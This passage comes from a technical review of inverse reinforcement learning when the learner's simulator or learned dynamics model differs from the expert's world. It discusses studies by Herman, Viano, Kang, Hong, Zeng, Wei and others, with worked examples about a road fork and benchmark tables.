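The learner had to estimate those two weights and nine transition models, one for each direction in each terrain and one for staying. The main baseline was maximum causal entropy IRL with transition probabilities fitted to the outcomes alone. The second baseline was relative entropy IRL, which reweights sample trajectories instead of planning in a model. It requires samples from a known policy, so the researchers generated them from the estimated dynamics and a rough estimate of the expert's policy.

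Joint estimation predicted the expert's behaviour better than both baselines, and the difference was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. Its transition model was also more accurate. Relative entropy IRL did worst, probably because it is based on the 2008 maximum-entropy method, which handles random transitions only approximately.

For the transfer test, the researchers applied the learned reward and the learned transition model to a second photograph and computed a policy there. Joint estimation again performed better, and the difference was significant at least with more than twelve demonstrations. But because the researchers transferred both parts together, an error in the reward could still offset an error in the dynamics, as the penalty did at the fork. A stricter test would have paired the learned reward with the true dynamics of the second map.

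None of the reported scores measures how close the inferred weights are to the planted ones, so the gain in reward accuracy is only inferred from better predictions. The inference is plausible, because a reward with only two weights can absorb little of the error in the dynamics. The learner was also given the locations of the forest cells and the fact that they all behaved alike. Without this information, avoidance of the forest would be ambiguous. Trees probably look darker than open ground from above, so an expert who avoids them may dislike dark cells or expect movement there to be unreliable.

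### Training against an opponent

Viano and colleagues leave the simulator as it is and make the learner robust to its errors. In principle, the learner should do well under the worst dynamics within some distance of the simulator's. Searching over all such dynamics is difficult, so they replace the search with a game against the opponent described earlier, who takes control with probability 1 − α. If the learner picks action a and the opponent picks action b, the values are

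Q(s, a, b) = r(s) + γ Σ (α P̂(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) P̂(s′ | s, b)) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp min_b Q(s, a, b)

The opponent always makes the most damaging choice, while the learner chooses with some randomness. Given a candidate reward, the algorithm solves this game and calculates how often the two players together visit each state. It raises the reward of states the expert visited more often than the players did, lowers it for states the expert visited less often, and solves the game again. When the players' visit frequencies match the expert's, the algorithm discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy.

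The game is a weaker test than testing against the worst nearby dynamics, because the opponent can only choose from consequences that actions already have in the simulator. So at the fork, no opponent could raise the simulated share of trips ending in the ditch to the real 6.2%.

Viano's small example, in which the expert's good action sometimes fails, shows how the game affects the policy and the reward. The table uses a 20% failure rate and γ = 0.9. The true reward per step is 2 higher in the good state than in the bad one.

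| Opponent in control | Learner takes good action | Return lost | Inferred difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 3.6 | 0.15 |
| 10% of the time | 89% | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 20% of the time | 100% | 0 | Grows without limit |

Using the right opponent removes the loss, but the inferred reward never settles on 2, because an expert who always takes the best action does not reveal the reward's scale. In this design, the return can be perfect even when the estimate of that scale is very poor.

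Viano and colleagues ran their main experiments on four grids with different planted rewards. In a fifth environment, ObjectWorld, the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects, and a neural network had to learn it. Each move had a set probability of sending the agent to a random cell anywhere on the grid, and was otherwise deterministic. That probability was 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 for the expert and 0, 0.05 or 0.10 for the learner, which gave 15 combinations. The largest mismatch was just under 0.4 in L1 distance. They evaluated each learned policy by the planted reward it collected in the learner's environment.

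Ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL got steadily worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's. The robust version stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, ordinary IRL was generally stable, and the robust version sometimes did slightly worse.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the robust method's performance, because the main results use the best-performing of several opponent strengths, and finding the best one requires the true reward. Viano's team suggests setting 1 − α to half the estimated L1 distance between the two environments. A learner could do this without knowing the reward if it had a reasonable estimate of the expert's dynamics.

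A separate test varied the expert's noise while holding the learner's at 0.05. The performance of ordinary IRL declined as soon as the expert's noise moved away from that value. With an opponent in control 5% of the time, the decline began only once the expert's noise passed 0.10, and with one in control 10% of the time, only past 0.15. Each additional 0.05 of opponent strength therefore let the learner tolerate about 0.05 more mismatch. But when the expert's noise was within 0.05 of the learner's, the stronger opponent gave worse results than the weaker one, because the learner was guarding against disturbances larger than any that occurred. Overestimating the mismatch did little harm compared with the steady decline from underestimating it.

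The continuous version of the task was a plane with a region of very low reward around the origin, between the start and the goal. With probability ε, the environment ignored the agent's action and moved it 0.1 units towards the origin, which is farther than the agent could travel in one step. Tables can't be used to solve the game in a continuous space, so both players learned by trial and error, and the reward update used relative entropy IRL. Over the same 15 noise combinations and five random seeds, the robust version outperformed the ordinary one. The random jumps in the grids are a fairer test, because the disturbance in this task always pushes the agent towards the worst place, much as an opponent would, which made the method unusually well matched to the error.

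All these scores come from the learner's own environment. They show whether a robot with known dynamics can learn from an expert whose body or surroundings differ from its own. If the learner's environment is a flawed simulator and the policy will run in the expert's world, the relevant score is the return in the expert's world, which is not reported.

### Correcting the reward for the difference in dynamics

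Kang and colleagues address the arrangement that most concerns practitioners, with demonstrations from the real world and training in a simulator. They build on adversarial IRL, whose classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

D = exp f / (exp f + π)

where π is the probability of the action under the learner's policy. After training, f serves as the reward.

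If the expert acted under other dynamics, some demonstrated moves may be impossible in the simulator. Kang's team therefore looks for an f that would make an agent in the simulator produce the same trajectories as the expert did in the real world. They take the probability of an expert trajectory to be proportional to the product, over its steps, of P(s′ | s, a) exp r(s, a). A trajectory in the simulator has P̂ in place of P and f in place of r. The two agree if, at every step,

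r = f + Δ, where Δ = log P̂(s′ | s, a) − log P(s′ | s, a)

So the discriminator uses f + Δ when it judges a demonstration and f alone when it judges a simulated rollout.

P is unknown, so the method estimates Δ with two further classifiers. One estimates the probability that a transition came from the simulator, given the state, action and next state. The other makes the same estimate from the state and action alone. By Bayes' rule, Δ is the log-odds from the first classifier minus the log-odds from the second. The subtraction matters because an action may be more common in one set of recordings even if its consequences are the same in both.

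If the data at the fork contain equal numbers of real and simulated short-road trips, a trip that ended in the ditch came from the simulator with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%, which is a log-odds of −1.39. The classifier that receives only the choice of road gives even odds, or a log-odds of zero, so Δ is −1.39 for the ditch. The same calculation gives 0.17 for the goal.

Training these classifiers requires real-world transitions beyond the demonstrations. The method runs the current policy in the simulator every round, and also in the real world once every 30 or 100 rounds, depending on the task. This is far less real interaction than adversarial IRL normally uses, but it still involves running unfinished policies on the real system.

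### Whether the learned reward is still the expert's

Rearranging the equation gives f = r − Δ, so the learned f combines the expert's reward with a term that depends on the simulator's errors. For the short road at the fork, f is 0.17 lower than the true reward when the trip reaches the goal and 1.39 higher when it ends in the ditch. Anyone who read f as the driver's reward would wrongly conclude that the driver places some value on ending in the ditch.

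The extra term is a simulator artefact by construction. Kang and colleagues want a reward that trains a good policy in the simulator, and the term helps because it discourages moves that work only there. A researcher who wanted the expert's reward would have to add Δ back, and the result would depend on the accuracy of the two classifiers. Improving the simulator would change Δ and make the old f inappropriate.

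At the fork, f also fails to reproduce the driver's choices. In the simulator the two adjustments average −0.09, so the short road is worth 8.46 instead of 8.55, and a soft-optimal driver would take it 61% of the time. The real driver takes it 31% of the time, and matching that would require a penalty of 1.35. The correction is too small because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and ignores how much worse the ditch is than the goal. This happens because the formula for trajectories, like the 2008 maximum-entropy model, treats a lucky outcome as something the agent chose.

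Kang's experiments would not have exposed this weakness because they ran in MuJoCo, a physics engine with deterministic transitions. Determinism causes a different problem, because it makes the true Δ zero where the two environments agree and infinite where they disagree. The classifiers instead give a finite value that depends on the details of their training, so the method needs an adjustable multiplier on Δ.

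### A longer wall and disabled joints

The "real world" in these experiments is itself a simulation, because Kang and colleagues needed to know the true reward. In the first task, a point has to travel around a wall to a goal on the other side. The simulator's wall is longer than the one in the expert's maze, so it blocks the demonstrated path around the corner. Ordinary adversarial IRL, trained in the simulator on these demonstrations, learned a reward that was highest near the blocked corner, and its agent lingered there. With the correction, the agent went around the longer wall, but the failure returned when the multiplier on Δ was small.

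In the other tasks, simulated robots had to run forwards. The expert's robots worked fully, but those in the learner's simulator had disabled joints. Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, had a disabled shoulder and hip, and the four-legged Ant had four disabled hind-leg joints. As expected, copying the expert's policy directly gave poor results in all three tasks.

Kang's team compared the method with six baselines over three random seeds. The method earned far more of the planted reward than the baselines in the maze and on Ant, but on Half Cheetah it was only comparable with the best of them. One baseline inferred a reward by adversarial IRL in the expert's environment and transferred it to the simulator, which avoids the mismatch during inference. This baseline did badly, but it had only the same small number of real-world rollouts as the new method, so its failure is little evidence of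 how it would do with plenty of real interaction.

Adversarial IRL, which explicitly infers a reward, also did worse in the simulator than generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method that does not recover one. Kang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may have distorted a reward that depended only on the state. Their result fits the earlier example in which a state-only reward exaggerated the driver's aversion to the ditch.

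The scores again come from the simulator. The study did not cover moving the resulting policy to the real world, and later work on the same correction suggests caution about that step. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the correction in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*. They trained policies in one environment with the correction and then ran them in another. In one set of tests, the training robot had a joint that was frozen all or most of the time. In another, gravity was 1.5 times as strong in the second environment. The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

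| Robot | Frozen joint, in training | Frozen joint, after the move | Gravity, in training | Gravity, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 4,897 | 653 |
| Ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 2,170 | 1,587 |
| Walker2d | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,130 | 257 |
| Reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −17.2 | −55.3 |

The correction makes a policy's trajectories in training resemble good trajectories in the other environment, but the same actions produce different trajectories once the policy is moved there. Guo and colleagues explain that the correction is safe when the best policy for the new environment behaves similarly in both environments. They found that it worked well when the robot was intact in training and broken in the new environment. Kang used the reverse setup, in which the simulated robot had disabled joints and the expert's robot had working ones. A policy trained in that simulator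 would probably perform much worse on a fully working robot.

Guo's remedy is a further round of imitation, in which a new policy learns, under the new dynamics, to reproduce the sequence of states from training. On Half Cheetah with a frozen joint, this raised the return under the new dynamics from 4,133 to 7,067. The original sequence of states was still a good one to follow, but the policy needed different actions to produce it.

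### Experts with false beliefs

In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner assumed the correct dynamics and the expert did not. The first set used three grids, each eight cells by four, with a goal, some lava and a waypoint. Reaching the goal earned 3, and stopping at the waypoint earned 1 per step. An agent that entered the lava could not leave and earned nothing there. Every move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, but the expert believed the chance was smaller. The more the expert underestimated it, the more it favoured the distant, dangerous goal over the safe waypoint.

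The learner was given everything except the value of the goal. It modelled the expert as soft-optimal with correct beliefs and selected the value that best explained the behaviour. To remove sampling error, Hong's team calculated the expert's exact occupancy measure instead of drawing demonstrations from it. They gradually increased the error in the expert's belief and recorded the KL divergence between the expert's real policy and the learner's model of it, along with the squared error in the inferred value.

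Small divergences went with small errors in all three grids, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence, in line with the team's bound. In one grid the error rose much faster with the false belief than in the others, but so did the divergence. The gap between the expert's behaviour and the learner's model was thus a better guide to the error in the reward than the gap between the expert's beliefs and the truth. This makes sense, since a false belief about part of the grid does no harm if it does not affect any choice. Experts who discounted the future too heavily produced the same pattern.

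The reassuring flattening of the error may come partly from a cap on the learner's estimates. The learner could only choose values between 1 and 4, and the true value was 3. A learner watching an overconfident expert head for a dangerous goal should overestimate the goal's value, but here it could not overestimate by more than 1.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander with continuous controls. The unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad, as a fraction of the screen's width. The experts held false beliefs about how strongly the engines accelerate the craft sideways, and a separate group of experts had not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues trained a policy for each false belief and drew 10,000 observations from it ten times. Again, a learner with a nearly correct model estimated the pad's position with little error.

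For the human data, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the demonstrator. The learner modelled this demonstrator as following the human policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α rose, the error in the learner's estimate of the pad's position fell, and there was no sign that a slightly wrong model could produce a terrible estimate.

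This is the only one of the four studies that includes human behaviour, and the result is encouraging, but the mixture limits how wrong the learner's model can be. When α is 1, the model is identical to the demonstrator, so any error is sampling noise. At any smaller α, the model gives each human action at least α times its true probability, so the KL divergence cannot exceed −log α, which is only 2.3 even when α is 0.1. This bound doesn't hold for a learner with a wrong simulator. Its model may give almost no probability to an action that people take often, and the learner then has to distort the reward heavily to account for that action.

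A later theoretical result supports the optimistic reading for one kind of error, where the learner misjudges how random the expert is. Villin and colleagues show that the resulting loss grows with the square of this error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

All the experiments by Hong and colleagues infer a single number from data that determine it. A learner with a false model of the driver can misjudge how much the driver values the goal, but it cannot infer a dislike of the short road if the reward function has no term for one. The experiments therefore measure how far an error in the model shifts the estimate when the reward function already has the right form. They do not test whether a learner with a flexible reward function would infer features that the expert's reward lacks, which is the more worrying kind of simulator artefact.

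### How planted errors differ from real ones

In nearly every experiment above, the mismatch was simple, such as a slip probability, a longer wall or a frozen joint. A real simulator is usually wrong in many places and by different amounts. For example, a tyre model may be accurate on dry, straight roads and poor on wet bends. Careful drivers take wet bends slowly or avoid them, so recordings of their driving contain the least evidence where the model is worst. An error that adds the same noise to every cell of a grid is unrelated to the expert's behaviour, so a few demonstrations anywhere are enough to reveal it.

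The researchers also knew what kind of error to expect, and several remedies match the form of the error they correct. An opponent who takes control 10% of the time matches an environment that ignores the agent 10% of the time, and separate transition models for forest and open ground match a world with exactly those two terrains. If a simulator omits a delay between the steering wheel and the tyres, the real car's next state depends on earlier actions as well as the current one, so no set of transition probabilities over the simulator's states can be correct. Neither method has a setting for this dependence on earlier actions.

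Planting the reward simplifies the expert too. Except for the ten Lunar Lander players, the experts were computed or trained policies, mostly based on the same soft-optimal model that the learner assumed. The learner's features could also usually express the planted reward exactly. With a human driver, errors in the simulator, the driver model and the choice of features all occur together, and a flexible reward can absorb any of them.

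For these reasons, failures in this design are more informative than successes. If a method fails when a single known parameter is wrong, as ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL and adversarial IRL did, it will probably do no better with a real simulator. Success is weaker evidence because the experimenters knew the size of the error and, in some cases, used the true reward to choose the settings.

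## Experiments with simulators learned from recorded data

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the simulator's errors. In offline IRL, the errors come from gaps in the data, and researchers don't know their size or direction in advance. The learner cannot interact with the world, so it fits a dynamics model to recorded transitions and draws its rollouts from that model. The model is usually accurate where recordings are plentiful and least reliable in states that the expert and the other recorded agents rarely visited.

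Most studies use a small set of demonstrations to show what the expert does and a larger set of transitions, often from less skilled behaviour, to show what actions lead to. The usual dynamics model is an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same transitions, each predicting a normal distribution over the next state. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a rough warning that predictions may be unreliable.

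A policy trained in a learned simulator may learn to exploit high-reward transitions that don't exist in reality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general precaution of training the policy on r(s, a) − λu(s, a) instead of r(s, a), where u measures the simulator's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In offline IRL, r is unknown, so the penalty can affect the reward that the learner infers.

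### Maximum likelihood with a cautious policy

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, set up the task as two nested problems. The outer problem is to find the reward parameters θ that make the expert's recorded actions most probable:

L(θ) = E_expert (Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ))

The inner problem is to find π_θ, the soft-optimal policy for that reward in the learned model P̂, with the penalty included. Absorbing λ into u, its values satisfy

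Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − u(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Solving the inner problem from scratch for every θ would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating θ. It improves the policy for 20 episodes inside the model, samples one expert trajectory and one rollout, and changes θ slightly to raise the expert trajectory's reward and lower the rollout's.

These updates do not quite maximise L. In the derivation of the maximum-entropy gradient, the values of later states cancelled because the expert and the learner faced the same dynamics. Here the learner plans with P̂ while the recordings come from the real dynamics P, so a remainder is left over. Zeng and colleagues write the likelihood as

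L(θ) = L̂(θ) + γ/(1 − γ) × E_expert (Σ (P̂ − P)(s′ | s, a) V(s′))

L̂(θ) = E_expert (Σ γᵗ (r − u)(sₜ, aₜ)) − E V(s₀)

The expectation in the first line is taken over the expert's occupancy measure. The learner can estimate L̂ using only the recordings for its first part and only the model for its second. The learner cannot compute the remainder without knowing P, so the algorithm drops the remainder and maximises L̂.

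In the fork example, dropping the remainder can completely change the ditch's inferred value. Suppose the learned model gives the short road a success probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8, with no penalty for uncertainty. The learner is given the long road's reward of −1 and may set the ditch's value anywhere from −40 to 10, the value of the goal. The ditch's true value is 0. The likelihood L is highest at −30, where the model reproduces the driver's 31% share for the short road. L̂ is highest at 10, where the predicted share is 73%. The remainder is about 1.7 at −30 and zero at 10, which is enough to reverse which of the two values scores higher. This is why fitting choices and matching visits gave opposite values for the ditch earlier in the report.

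If the learner can adjust only the reward for taking the short road, the remainder is the same for every candidate reward. Both objectives then give the earlier penalty of 1.35.

### How much of the world the recordings must cover

The remainder contains an average over the expert's states and actions. Zeng and colleagues therefore bound the gap between L and L̂ by a constant times the model's average L1 error on the state-action pairs the expert visits. They conclude that recordings need to cover only the part of the state-action space the expert uses.

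For a finite problem, they calculate how many transitions are enough for the reward that maximises L̂ to have a likelihood within ε of the best possible. This number is proportional to the number of state-action pairs the expert visits times the number of states the expert visits, divided by ε². It rises steeply with the horizon, because a longer horizon increases both the remainder and the largest possible V. Going from an effective horizon of 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of transitions by roughly 10,000.

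The saving in coverage is smaller than it sounds, because a soft-optimal expert may take any action in any reachable state, and the theorem requires several recordings of each. But in practice, rare actions contribute little to the average error, so the advice to concentrate on common ones still seems sound.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee concerns likelihood, not distance from the true reward. Even the best θ is only the reward that best explains the expert's behavior as that of a cautious agent acting in the learned model. Suppose the model is accurate on every road the driver takes but wrongly includes a free shortcut to the goal that the driver never uses. The coverage condition holds, but the learner has to infer a strong dislike of the shortcut to explain why the driver ignores it.

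The algorithm also has a stronger guarantee for simple rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, L̂ reaches its global maximum wherever its gradient is zero. If the reward is a neural network, Zeng and colleagues prove only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is small.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, do bound a distance between rewards. Their method continues to interact with the environment and builds the learned model into the reward through a shaping term. For every reward that explains the expert under the real dynamics, they prove that one exists under the learned dynamics within

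γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max

where |S| is the number of states, ε bounds the model's error and R_max the size of the reward. With γ = 0.9, 100 states and ε = 0.01, this comes to 9 R_max, although two rewards within the limits can never differ by more than 2 R_max. Like the earlier results on sets of rewards, it also leaves open whether an algorithm will find the nearby reward.

Zhan and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On the simulated walker Walker2d with added random noise, their method reached a return of 2,509 using ten expert trajectories, compared with 1,263 for the best of three adversarial methods. On HalfCheetah without noise, however, one of the adversarial methods outperformed theirs, 10,102 to 6,510. They suggest that their dynamics model was not accurate enough for HalfCheetah's more complicated motion.

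### Benchmark scores and reward transfer

Zeng and colleagues tested their method on three MuJoCo robots using D4RL, a public collection of recordings. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training a policy up to a set level, and "medium-expert" adds expert transitions to the medium ones. The table shows average returns as a percentage of the expert's, using five expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each. CLARE is the offline method by Yue and colleagues, and ValueDICE imitates the expert without inferring a reward or fitting a model.

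| Method and transition data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, medium | 70 | 63 | 74 |
| Zeng and colleagues, medium-replay | 87 | 76 | 74 |
| Zeng and colleagues, medium-expert | 95 | 92 | 78 |
| CLARE, medium-expert | 95 | 5 | 18 |
| ValueDICE, demonstrations only | 88 | 9 | 59 |
| Copying actions, demonstrations only | 80 | 37 | 43 |

The method came first in six of the nine combinations of robot and transition data, all on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Zeng and colleagues describe the gaps on Hopper, the third robot, as small, but with medium data their return there was a fifth below ValueDICE's. The best results came with medium-expert data, as expected from the coverage argument, and the number of demonstrations mattered much less. With a single expert trajectory and medium-expert data, the method reached 89% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah,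 compared with 23% for copying the expert's actions.

These scores measure the policy, which depends on both the inferred reward and the penalty. The penalty by itself keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, and in the medium-expert set much of that behaviour comes from the expert. Training a policy with the same penalty and a constant reward would show how much the inferred reward adds.

A transfer experiment tests the reward more directly. The researchers inferred a reward from the medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay transitions, and trained a new policy on the labelled data. They report the results only as curves and describe them as similar to the full method's results on medium-replay data. With ten expert trajectories, the full method reached 2,890 on Hopper, 9,383 on HalfCheetah and 4,093 on Walker2d.

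The reward therefore works with a second dataset, but both datasets come from the same robot with the same physics. Potential shaping and many simulator artefacts would do no harm in this test. Transfer to new dynamics, which Villin and colleagues study, is much harder.

### Whether the penalty leaks into the reward

The penalty doesn't depend on θ, so it does not appear in the gradient for θ, but it still affects the reward through the policy. If the expert often takes an action that the model is unsure about, the penalty makes the learner's policy avoid that action. The action then appears more often in the expert data than in the rollouts, so the update raises its reward until it offsets the penalty.

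Solving the equation for Q gives the size of the effect. If the learner knows the expert's policy and the values of later states, the inferred reward is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + u(s, a) + γ Σ (P − P̂)(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The last term is the simulator artefact described earlier, and the penalty appears as a bonus of the same size. The next table shows the inferred reward for taking the short road when the long road is well recorded and the short road carries a penalty of 0.5. The true reward for taking the short road is 0.

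| Short road's success probability in the model | Inferred reward without penalty | Inferred reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (too high) | −1.35 | −0.85 |
| 0.80 (correct) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 (too low) | 1.35 | 1.85 |

The penalty helps if the model is too optimistic and hurts if it is too pessimistic. An uncertainty estimate indicates at best the size of the model's error, not its sign, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

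*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), whose settings Zeng's team adopted, compared several penalties with the model's true error during rollouts on Hopper. The variance of the ensemble's predictions tracked that error most closely. The paper also found that longer rollouts combined with larger penalties usually produce better policies. For reward inference, a larger penalty also means a larger bonus to remove afterwards.

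Some penalties remain even with unlimited data. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a penalty equal to the largest spread predicted by any network in the ensemble. If a road really does lead into the ditch a fifth of the time, even a perfect model predicts a wide spread, so the inferred reward would always contain a bonus for taking risks. Disagreement between the networks is a better penalty in this respect because it shrinks as data accumulate.

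The updates never correct the reward in places that neither the expert nor the learner's policy visits. A neural network may assign high rewards there, and only the penalty keeps the policy away. Reusing the reward without the penalty removes that protection.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) deliberately penalises the reward by subtracting an upper bound on the artefact from each estimate, so with high probability the estimate never exceeds the true reward. This supports guarantees about policies trained on the estimate, but a low reward may mean either that the expert dislikes an action or that the action is rare in the recorded data. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) points out that such a penalty also gives the set of possible rewards a complicated, non-convex shape.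 Its method instead describes the set with linear inequalities.

### Inferring the expert's beliefs as well

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without an explicit penalty. They treat the dynamics model as the expert's own beliefs about the world and infer it together with the reward. Their objective is the average over the recordings of

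log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain the expert's choices. The second comes from assuming, before looking at the choices, that the expert's beliefs predict recorded outcomes well. This assumption is called a prior, and λ is its strength.

Some such assumption is necessary. Wei and colleagues prove that for any change in the dynamics, some change in the reward leaves the expert's policy the same. The artefact formula gives this change in reward. They conclude that joint estimation without a prior cannot generally recover the reward, and they include the method of Herman and colleagues in this category. This criticism is partly unfair, since Herman's objective also includes the recorded outcomes and corresponds to λ = 1.

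A large λ produces caution without a separate penalty. The model is then accurate on the expert's recorded transitions, so the remainder in Zeng's decomposition is negligible, leaving the expert's average reward minus V(s₀). The algorithm maximises this difference over both the reward and the model. Changing the model can increase the difference only by lowering V(s₀), that is, by predicting worse outcomes for the learner. The prior prevents this where there are recordings, so the model predicts bad outcomes where recordings are missing.

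Suppose a free forest track also leaves the fork, and nobody has ever recorded a trip on it. If a model predicts that the track leads to the goal, the learner has to infer that the driver dislikes forests. The cautious model treats the track as leading to the ditch. A driver indifferent to forests would then take it on only about 0.02% of trips, so the learner need not infer a dislike. That conclusion may be wrong if the track is good and the driver really does hate forests.

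Wei and colleagues checked the inferred reward itself in a five-by-five grid, using 100 expert trajectories. They expressed the reward as each square's probability of being the goal. In the true reward, one corner had a probability of 1.

| Method | Probability on the goal | Probability on the goal and its two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted first, then reward | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
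| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With a moderate or strong prior, the inferred reward was concentrated near the goal. With the weakest prior, the model allowed diagonal moves that were impossible in the grid, mostly toward the goal's corner. Because the expert kept heading there, these moves made its actions look better than they were. The experiment uses only one small grid, but it compares the inferred reward with the planted one, which the robot benchmarks don't do.

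The experiments used the same three robots and types of transition data as Zeng's team, with ten expert trajectories. At least one of two versions of the method did best in six of nine settings and came very close in two more. Zeng's method was clearly better on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, where the recordings covered the expert's behaviour poorly and the worst-case model was probably too pessimistic. The version that solves the joint problem more fully usually scored higher but trained less stably. The method avoids a penalty but still needs tuning, because with too little weight on the pessimistic part, the policy exploited the model severely.

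Their bound on lost performance explains why the policy still has to stay near the expert. The bound grows with the square root of the model's error on the expert's data, multiplied by a factor that includes the largest ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's for any state-action pair. If the learner often goes where the expert almost never does, the bound becomes too large to be useful.

In the robot experiments, the prior had a hundred times the weight of the term that makes the model pessimistic. With a prior this strong, we can learn little from the fitted dynamics about what the expert believed. They match the recorded outcomes where there are any and are pessimistic elsewhere by design. A driver who wrongly believes that the familiar short road succeeds 95% of the time would again appear to enjoy danger, because the recorded data would keep the model's estimate at 80%. Lowering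 λ allows the model to fit such beliefs, but also allows the imaginary diagonal moves.

### Training the model and the reward against each other

*OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward and the dynamics model together, and trains a policy only afterwards. The reward r(s, s′) depends on a state and the next one. Each update takes states and actions from the expert's recordings, raises the reward for the next states that were recorded, and lowers it for the next states that the model generates. The model is trained to generate next states with a high reward, with an entropy bonus that keeps its predictions varied.

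Ordinary IRL compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's, but OffSim uses the expert's actions on both sides and compares real outcomes with the model's. The reward therefore rises for outcomes that are more common in reality than in the model. At the fork, the optimistic model produces too few trips into the ditch, so the update would raise the ditch's reward. With a perfect model, the two sides cancel, and a term that keeps rewards small pulls the reward to zero.

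The entropy bonus prevents this by keeping the model more random than the world. The reward then favours next states typical of the expert over a range of alternatives. This signal helps a running robot imitate the expert, but it describes what usually followed the expert's actions, which depends on the physics as much as on the expert's preferences.

Another oddity of the model's printed objective is that no term links the next state to the action, so at an exact optimum every action in a given state would have the same consequences. A policy could hardly learn to run in such a simulator. The published policies did learn to run, so the trained networks presumably do not reach that optimum. The policy training also includes a term that pulls the policy towards the expert's recorded actions.

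OffSim+, an extended version, also uses recordings of less skilled policies and requires the expert's average reward to exceed theirs by a set margin. Ahn and colleagues compared both versions with Zeng's method, CLARE and two others on 15 combinations of robot and data, and theirs came first in 13. With expert data on HalfCheetah, OffSim's policy scored 11,215, compared with 10,462 for Zeng's method and 4,975 for CLARE. Each method had only 20,000 recorded steps, far fewer than the million or more in Zeng's own experiments, so the comparison mostly shows how well the methods work with little data.

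The researchers also tested the model and the reward separately. With the reward held fixed, training in the more random model raised the return on HalfCheetah with expert data from 10,483 to 11,215. On transitions not used to train the reward, expert data scored nearly 1 on average, medium data about 0.18 and random data about −0.28, almost exactly as on the training data. The reward can therefore tell the sources apart, as the margin requires, but it could do so without capturing the expert's objective.

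### Doing without a learned model

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) does not use a dynamics model. It learns a Q function from recorded transitions using conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data and raises those of common ones. It then updates the reward and repeats both steps.

The obvious update would adjust the reward to make the expert's actions more probable. But Park notes that with Q held fixed those probabilities don't depend on the reward, so the gradient is zero. Instead, the method fits the reward to

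Q(s, a) − γ log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b)

where s′ is the recorded next state. Without the conservative term, this would simply return the reward that produced Q, and nothing would change. The conservative term therefore supplies the entire learning signal. Working through the equations for a problem small enough to store in tables, each full round changes the reward by

α (1 − π_Q(a | s) / π_D(a | s))

where α is the strength of the conservative term, π_Q is the soft-optimal policy for the current Q, and π_D is how often the action occurs in the data. If the current reward predicts the short road on 63% of trips and the driver takes it on 31%, the update lowers the reward for the short road by about α and raises the reward for the long road by about half of α. The changes stop when prediction and data agree.

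Caution can distort the reward in Zeng's method, whereas here the reward is learned through it. The drawback is that if the dataset also includes recordings by non-experts, π_D describes the mixture, and the reward will explain the mixture too. Errors in the dynamics can also affect this method. For recorded actions, averaging over the recorded next states is equivalent to using a table of observed frequencies, so a few unlucky trips into the ditch still distort the result. The method does avoid the errors that build up when a neural network predicts many steps in a row.

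Park proves that the procedure converges to a reward under which the expert is optimal, but assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward uniquely. That assumption removes the ambiguity that makes IRL difficult.

Park tested the method on four simulated robots, using either one or ten expert trajectories. With one trajectory, it outperformed action copying, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three of the robots, while ValueDICE did slightly better on HalfCheetah. Park criticised Zeng's method as complex and computationally demanding but did not compare against it.

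The evaluation is still a better test of the reward than most. After inference, a new policy trains on the fixed reward in the real test environment, with no learned model or penalty to keep it near the data, so it could find states outside the recorded data where the reward is misleadingly high. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), which presents another offline method that needs no model rollouts, uses the same kind of test on a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two harder manipulation tasks, it uses only the much easier test of whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones.

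### Spending a little real interaction on the model

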